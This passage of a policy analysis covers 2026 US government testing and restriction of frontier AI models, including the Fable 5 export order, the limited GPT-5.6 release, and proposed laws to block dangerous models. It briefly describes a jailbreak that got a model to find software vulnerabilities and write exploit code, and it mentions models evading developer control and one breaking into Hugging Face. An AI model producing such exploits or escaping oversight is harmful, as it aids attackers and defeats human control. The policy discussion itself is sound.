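The government also wants to use the models it tests. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One points out that this could mean, for example, testing models, buying them as a service or running them on government computers. The NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Under a June national security directive, defence and intelligence agencies are to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

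A customer can learn things about a model that a short test would miss, but the NSA's own work could give it reasons to prefer a model with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some of its limits on military use. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. If the NSA put an Anthropic model above the cyber threshold during such a dispute, outsiders could not tell whether the test results justified the decision, because the benchmark is secret.

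The administration also promotes the industry. The order begins with a commitment not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Cairncross, whose office has a central part in the testing programme, told a security conference in August that the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. He argued that any rules made by a traditional regulator would be obsolete within 48 hours. On the same day, according to Nextgov, the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of the programme.

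This exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer that finds a weakness in a closed model after release can change the model's filters, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train away the refusals. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Without a test, the NSA may not find out that an open-weight model has crossed the threshold until attackers also have a copy. The administration may think that American open-weight models are not yet good enough at hacking to reach it.

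A separate testing body with secure funding and a duty to publish would reduce these conflicts. CAISI is the obvious candidate, since it is a civilian agency that used to publish its findings and does not run spying operations. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, and it would need protection from the White House and more money. It also needs a clearer task. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. One reason for it is that the government has classified information about weapons and attackers that private auditors lack. The government could also have the power to demand records, but that would require a law, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

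## What happened when the US government restricted releases in 2026?

The US government intervened in two releases in June 2026, while it was still writing its framework for testing models. It ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two models that customers were already using and asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
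| June 12 | Receives an export control order and switches off both models | |
| June 26 | Gets permission to restore Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| June 30 | Announces the end of the export controls | |
| July 1 | Restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| July 9 | | Releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

### The order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model released with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem on June 11 during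 a White House call about something else.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives differing accounts of the next day from the two sides. An official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned only a "national security threat".

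The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

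### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much milder jailbreak, in which Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit code.

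This is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique that gets a routine answer out of a model might also get a dangerous one. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

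The government has said much less about its evidence. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the possibility of such use does not explain why the models' safeguards would fail to prevent it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, officials restricted the models on June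 12 either against their own testers' view of the safeguards or before they had it.

CAISI and several other groups tested the safeguards. Before the launch, US government testers, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking them, and none found a universal jailbreak.

The government also did not say how serious a jailbreak has to be before it will restrict a model. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and no export order followed. Officials could reasonably tolerate a worse jailbreak in a weaker model, but nobody outside the government knows whether they weighed the severity of the jailbreaks against the models' capabilities.

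### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One, in a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

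Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The order covered all foreign nationals, but the regulation concerns military intelligence users from certain countries. A more basic problem is that using Fable may not count as an export. The export rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never see its weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

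The government could answer that a foreign company might train its own model on a huge number of Fable's replies, a process called distillation. According to the essay, this argument would probably not be enough, because BIS does not apply the same rule to object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that could cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

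Members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process required for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The controls ended a week later, with the legal question still open.

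### Why the restriction ended

The government first restored some access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a June 26 letter in which Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Restrictions on Fable stayed in place. This sequence makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who could use the models.

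Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government tests. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. The exact terms are secret. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* quotes a passage that lets the department bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

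Any of these steps, or just the passage of time, could have ended the restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said at the start that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the condition, the new classifier may have made little difference.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

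The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government that its first partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stronger government role, with each customer needing government approval. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for a month and had not expected such severe limits.

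| | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The strongest version, Sol, found flaws in two browsers but did not build a complete attack by itself | Whether officials had identified a specific danger |
| Legal authority | The government made a request, and OpenAI called its compliance voluntary | What officials would have done if OpenAI had refused |
| Threshold | OpenAI judged Sol to be below its own Critical level | What threshold the government applied |
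| Tests of safeguards | OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks, and hired outside testers | Whether government testers attacked the safeguards |
| Changes | OpenAI planned to use the preview to reduce mistaken refusals | Whether officials asked for any changes |
| End of the restriction | The government approved a broad launch, which followed on July 9 | What satisfied the government |

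OpenAI probably would not have limited the launch without the government's request. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access, although OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It complied because it thought doing so was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

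The company could also see that Anthropic's public model was still offline. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

### Security, licensing or pressure?

Officials say the order against Anthropic was a necessary response to a security risk. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials described it as a last resort. On June 12 they had a warning from a credible company about a model with exceptional hacking skills. If the warning was right, waiting could have led to serious attacks, while a needless pause would have interrupted customers' service for a few days. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but a much less convincing one for a worldwide shutdown of nearly three weeks if Anthropic could quickly show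 that other public models gave the same answers.

The shutdown also raised concerns abroad. At the G7 summit that June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that the US government's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm both foreign economies and American AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Critics see the restrictions as the beginnings of a licensing system. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to one, though no single step created it. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He used the same description in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article, so the two articles represent one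 person's view. But the idea has support from other political camps. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval.

The licensing reading fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI waited for approval before launching the model broadly. It fits Fable less well, because a licence normally protects a company that obeys its conditions. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it still lost the right to offer the model to foreigners three days after releasing it.

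Others suspect the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the dispute.

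The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken the suspicion that the government singled Anthropic out, since they affected OpenAI too. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats them as an answer to whether it did. They don't rule it out entirely, because the government ordered Anthropic to comply but only asked OpenAI. According to officials, though, Anthropic had already refused a request.

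The three explanations are compatible. An official could have worried about the jailbreak, wanted more control over releases and disliked Anthropic, all at the same time. Some unpublished documents would show how much each mattered:

- A government assessment written before 5:21 p.m. on June 12 would support the security explanation if it showed the jailbreak unlocking abilities that other public models lacked.
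- Tests of the same technique on other companies' models would show whether the government applied one standard to everyone.
- Messages between officials could show whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision.
- The text of the August framework would show whether a developer can go ahead with a release when officials object.

Events could also settle the last question. If a developer released a powerful new model against the government's wishes and faced no consequences, the licensing explanation would be much less convincing.

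### Limits that developers chose themselves

Developers also restricted releases voluntarily. In April, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking capabilities, and it planned to do the same with Mythos 5. In October, Google and OpenAI limited the initial releases of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra.

When a developer limits its own release, it chooses the first users and can change the list whenever it likes. This is faster than negotiating with a government, but the developer can favour its best customers, and a hospital left off the list has nobody to appeal to. Government control could make access fairer if officials chose partners by published criteria. With Mythos 5, officials took over part of the choice but published no criteria. Lutnick decided which organisations went on the approved list and reserved the right to change it "at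 any time".

Government reviews can now stay secret, which also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a limit on a release. A company that announces a cautious first release may be following its own judgement, a government request or both.

### What the developers could not plan for

When Anthropic launched Fable, it could not have known what kind of jailbreak would lead to an export order. Anthropic has since joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in proposing to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. But it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high for ease of use. A shared scale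 would therefore not have settled the dispute, but both sides could have used it to focus on the added ability, which testers can measure.

Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to act, but the government had no deadline for lifting the licence requirement, which its letter imposed "until further notice". OpenAI could promise customers only that a broad release would come within weeks.

The government published no order or explanation, so other developers could learn little from the case. News organisations that had seen copies of Lutnick's letters reported their contents, and National Law Review found that nothing about the Anthropic case ever appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A company planning its next release still couldn't tell whether Fable had returned because of a better classifier or a promise to cooperate.

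Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the Commerce Department, which had restricted its models. It got the models back through talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily. A smaller developer might not get daily talks and might run out of money before a court heard its case. The August framework may also make it harder to know whom to approach. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that various officials conduct the reviews, with no single office in charge.

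## What do laws require, and what would a power to block a release need?

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June relied on export rules because no American law lets an official stop the release of an AI model for being unsafe. The European Union, California, New York and China all have laws on releasing powerful models, but only China's requires developers to get approval first.

### Four laws

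The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2, 2025, these developers have had to test their models and try to break them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

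The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires an outside evaluator, though the Act itself does not. The code, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as a model they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

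Before a release, a signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the day of the release, or within 15 working days after it if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office may therefore not see the argument for a release until the day customers get the model. After an incident, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

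The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules mostly do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal work.

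California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on transparency. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill requires companies to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The most extensive duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company can report that none were, as it can under the Seoul commitments.

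Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would hold companies to the commitments in their own frameworks. That also gives companies a reason to commit to less. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and keeps another "for real". The most useful part of SB 53 for outside verification may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because it gives the state's attorney general grounds to ask whether a safety claim is true. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

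New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

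Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has chatbots tested before they launch and publishes a list of those it accepts. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

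The American and European laws contain no requirement this exact. But most of the risks on the Chinese list concern content, starting with political content, and a 95% refusal rate, like OpenAI's 91.5%, is little evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker. The Chinese rules also don't cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

| Law | Who checks | Against what standard | Can the authorities stop a release? |
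|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, outside evaluators if it signed the code, and the AI Office if it chooses to | Acceptable systemic risk, by criteria the developer writes and the AI Office can question | They do not approve releases, but can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | No, they can only seek fines |
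| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | Its own published framework | No, they can only seek fines |
| China, interim measures | The developer or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator | A national list of content and security risks, with pass rates | Yes, for services to the public |

### What should trigger a block

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model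 evading its developer's control.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, or one that criminals use for fraud. Such harms could arguably be left to lawsuits and ordinary consumer law, since withdrawing a model also hurts everyone who uses it properly. However, Anthropic's draft uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide when the government may act at all, while California's SB 53 uses them only to define the risks that a company must plan for.

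The word "imminent" could be a greater obstacle. In the earlier example of a novice with a safeguarded model, it took 90 days for the model's help to give the novice a 4% chance of success. A developer could argue on day one that nothing was imminent, and by day 89 the novice would have most of the answers. A judge might also hesitate to call the risk imminent if a model were expected to cause one additional mass-casualty attack every five years, even though that risk may be intolerable.

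Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, offered a better trigger when he defended the draft. He said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). An evaluator can test for both before anyone is in danger. The law would still have to define "insufficient", and the $1 billion figure can't do that because it measures how bad an incident would be, not how likely.

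The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, does take likelihood into account. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This would allow a very useful model to be very dangerous. For example, a model whose medical discoveries were expected to save 10,000 lives a year could pass even if attackers were expected to kill 9,000 people a year with its help. A developer could also inflate the estimate of benefits, which is at least as uncertain as the estimate of risk. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to check.

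### Who has to prove what

Even with a fixed limit, the outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof. In the invented biological example, the tolerance was 0.05 incidents a year and each of the three inputs was uncertain by a factor of about three. With that much uncertainty, the estimated share of attempts that get past the safeguards would have to reach very different levels before a court stopped the release:

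| Rule | Release blocked if estimated evasion is above |
|---|---|
| The government must show with 95% confidence that the risk exceeds the limit | about 3.4% |
| The government must show that this is more likely than not | 0.5% |
| The developer must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit | about 0.075% |

At the example's evasion rate of 2%, the central estimate of the risk was four times the tolerance. A government that needed 95% confidence that the risk exceeded the tolerance still could not block the release. The strictest rule for the developer is about 45 times as demanding as the strictest rule for the government, although the model, the safeguards and the limit are the same.

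American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. That standard would be reasonable here if the claim were that the risk exceeds a stated limit. If the government instead had to show that a catastrophe would probably happen, it would almost never win, because even a very dangerous model might have only a small chance of causing one in any year. There is a good argument for making the developer prove its case before a release, since it holds most of the evidence. After a release, when customers depend on the model, it is fairer to put the burden on the government.

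### Evaluators, deadlines and appeals

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess both the company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the Gujarat audits showed that an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still worry about next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring evaluators of the largest developers to hold a licence, which they could get only by demonstrating their independence from the AI industry. They could lose it if a model they had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give evaluators a reason to report problems, though a lenient one might go unpunished for years because catastrophes are rare.

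The draft does better on access. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, praises the draft for keeping auditors continuously employed and giving them stronger rights to information than the FRONTIER Act does. He thinks the access provision needs more work, partly because it may conflict with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

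An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If an evaluator noticed a serious weakness in the second week of a three-month review, the government might not hear of it for ten more weeks. A better rule would start the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good evidence of the risk. The department and the court also need deadlines, or the model could stay in use while they deliberate.

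Going through a court solves several problems that the June order left open. Federal rules require a judge who grants an injunction to state the reasons and describe exactly what it forbids, and the losing side can appeal. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless extended. By contrast, Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Some evidence would have to stay secret, so the judge might need technical advisers who could examine it in private.

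Finally, a blocking power has to cover more than new releases. A power limited to those would have been useless against a jailbreak reported after launch, like Fable 5's, and would miss models that a company uses internally, including the unreleased one that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's draft covers a model's use as well as its release. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that, under the draft, no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Developers also have to be technically able to obey an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require them to maintain ways of shutting their systems down.

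### The other proposals

Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two respects. That House bill would create a Commerce Department official to write binding rules for safety frameworks and evaluators, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development without a judge's involvement, which Anthropic's draft requires. Anthropic's draft also drops one of the dangers in Amodei's June proposal. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) lists four categories of risk that would have justified a block under that proposal, including automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

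| Proposal (2026) | What could lead to a block | Who would decide | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | An "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as present or impending | The commerce secretary | Yearly audits for large developers, and licensed evaluators for the largest |
| Senate negotiations, September | A model that the government considers unsafe | Possibly a federal court | Government auditors |
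| Anthropic's draft, October | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage threshold | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Registered evaluators |
| Amodei's principles, November | A new model that developers want to use to build the next, or a dangerous training run or release | The government, including a qualified agency | Auditors and evaluators inside the company |

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike Anthropic's draft, this would start with the developer's evidence. On September 29, a single objection in the Senate stopped a bill for mandatory reviews of AI models. The Senate can pass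 a bill without a vote only if nobody objects, so the objection doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

Amodei outlined his five principles for legislation in November, six weeks after the leak, and they add a rule about speed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days, with an exception for safety work. A waiting period covers the internal use that most release rules miss, and an evaluator could check compliance against records of which models did which work.

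OpenAI's proposal also covers future models. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing the next limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it with the government. Somebody would still have to measure intelligence in a way companies couldn't game and judge whether the proof was good enough.

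The proposals differ most on what would happen to state laws. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Amodei moved towards their position in November, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Cimino had already promised to narrow Anthropic's draft, for instance by letting states set standards for evaluators.

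### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The bills partly address this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An audit costing $5 million a year would be less than 0.1% of such a company's revenue.

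Those exemptions are also a problem because a small company can make a dangerous model by modifying someone else's, and the cost of building one from scratch may fall. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Anthropic's June framework, as The Decoder describes it, would review its thresholds every year and eventually replace computing power with a measure of capability. That is the better approach. More small developers would then have to pay for evaluations, which worries Sacks, but the government could pay for them instead.

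A company can also benefit from a rule by making it weak. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, warns that rules aimed only at large developers let those developers write them. Anthropic wrote a bill that limits when the government can stop Anthropic, which is a fair example. Mowshowitz suspects the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears no enforcement at all. Amodei's reversal on state laws suggests that public criticism can partly counteract companies' influence over the rules.

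### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a model is expression too. An appeals panel accepted a related argument in 1999, when it held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint, but the full court later withdrew that ruling.

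The government would reply that it was regulating what a product does. That argument is more convincing for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where a court could order stronger filters without banning the model, than for open weights, which a developer publishes as a file. For cases of extreme danger, the government also has a precedent from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. But the government dropped that case about six months later, after others had published similar information, and banning a model would be just as pointless if a comparable one was freely available.

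Careful procedure would help a law survive a court challenge. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and to bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft roughly follows this pattern. A rule that made developers prove safety before every release would be easier to challenge, even though it might be the best rule for safety.

Disclosure duties are also vulnerable to legal challenge. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act does not make its override of state laws depend on its federal duties. If a court struck down the bill's disclosure rules, the override could survive, leaving neither state nor federal rules in place. Congress could prevent this by adding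 one sentence that makes the override depend on the federal duties.

### Political abuse

The shutdown of Fable 5 made it easy to imagine a president using a blocking power against a company he dislikes. Bullock accepts that this gives even people who take safety seriously a reason to weaken emergency powers. Amodei's June proposal asked for guarantees against political favour. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge on June 12 that Amazon's jailbreak created an imminent risk of catastrophe. That would have been difficult if eight models could write the same exploit code.

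A court gives less protection against favouritism. A judge can refuse an unjustified request to block a model but can't act if the department never asks. Since the draft would also bar every other federal agency from intervening, an administration could shield a favoured company by doing nothing. Congress could let someone else, such as a state attorney general, bring the case. The FRONTIER Act already lets attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals. A milder remedy would require the department to explain publicly why it did not act on an evaluator's warning.

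### Delay

Sacks has compared pre-release testing to the queues at an American driving licence office. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products and that China would win if AI developers had to wait that long.

How long a model waits depends on the number of review teams. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn. If each needed a 30-day review and one team handled them in turn, the fourth would wait about 86 days. With four teams, it would wait 30 days. A law could also let a release go ahead when the deadline passes unless the government has gone to court. Understaffing would then not block models by default, and reviewers would be under pressure to finish, but a model would also get through if they ran out of time.

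Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. One 30-day review would use up at most a sixth of a six-month lead. Delays from successive reviews would not necessarily accumulate, because developers can train the next model while they wait. His 60- to 90-day rule would reduce the lead more, because it is meant to slow the building of the next model.

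### Foreign and open-weight models

A national law can't stop a release in another country. It can cover foreign companies that sell in its own market, as the EU's does, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. Blocking an American model would achieve little if a foreign one offered the same dangerous help without safeguards. If the American model were six months ahead of foreign ones, a block could still give hospitals and software companies those six months to prepare.

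No court can recall a model's weights once they are public, so any review of a domestic open-weight model has to happen before release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. For foreign models, the remaining option is agreement between governments. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not stop either country from releasing a model.

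### What could become law

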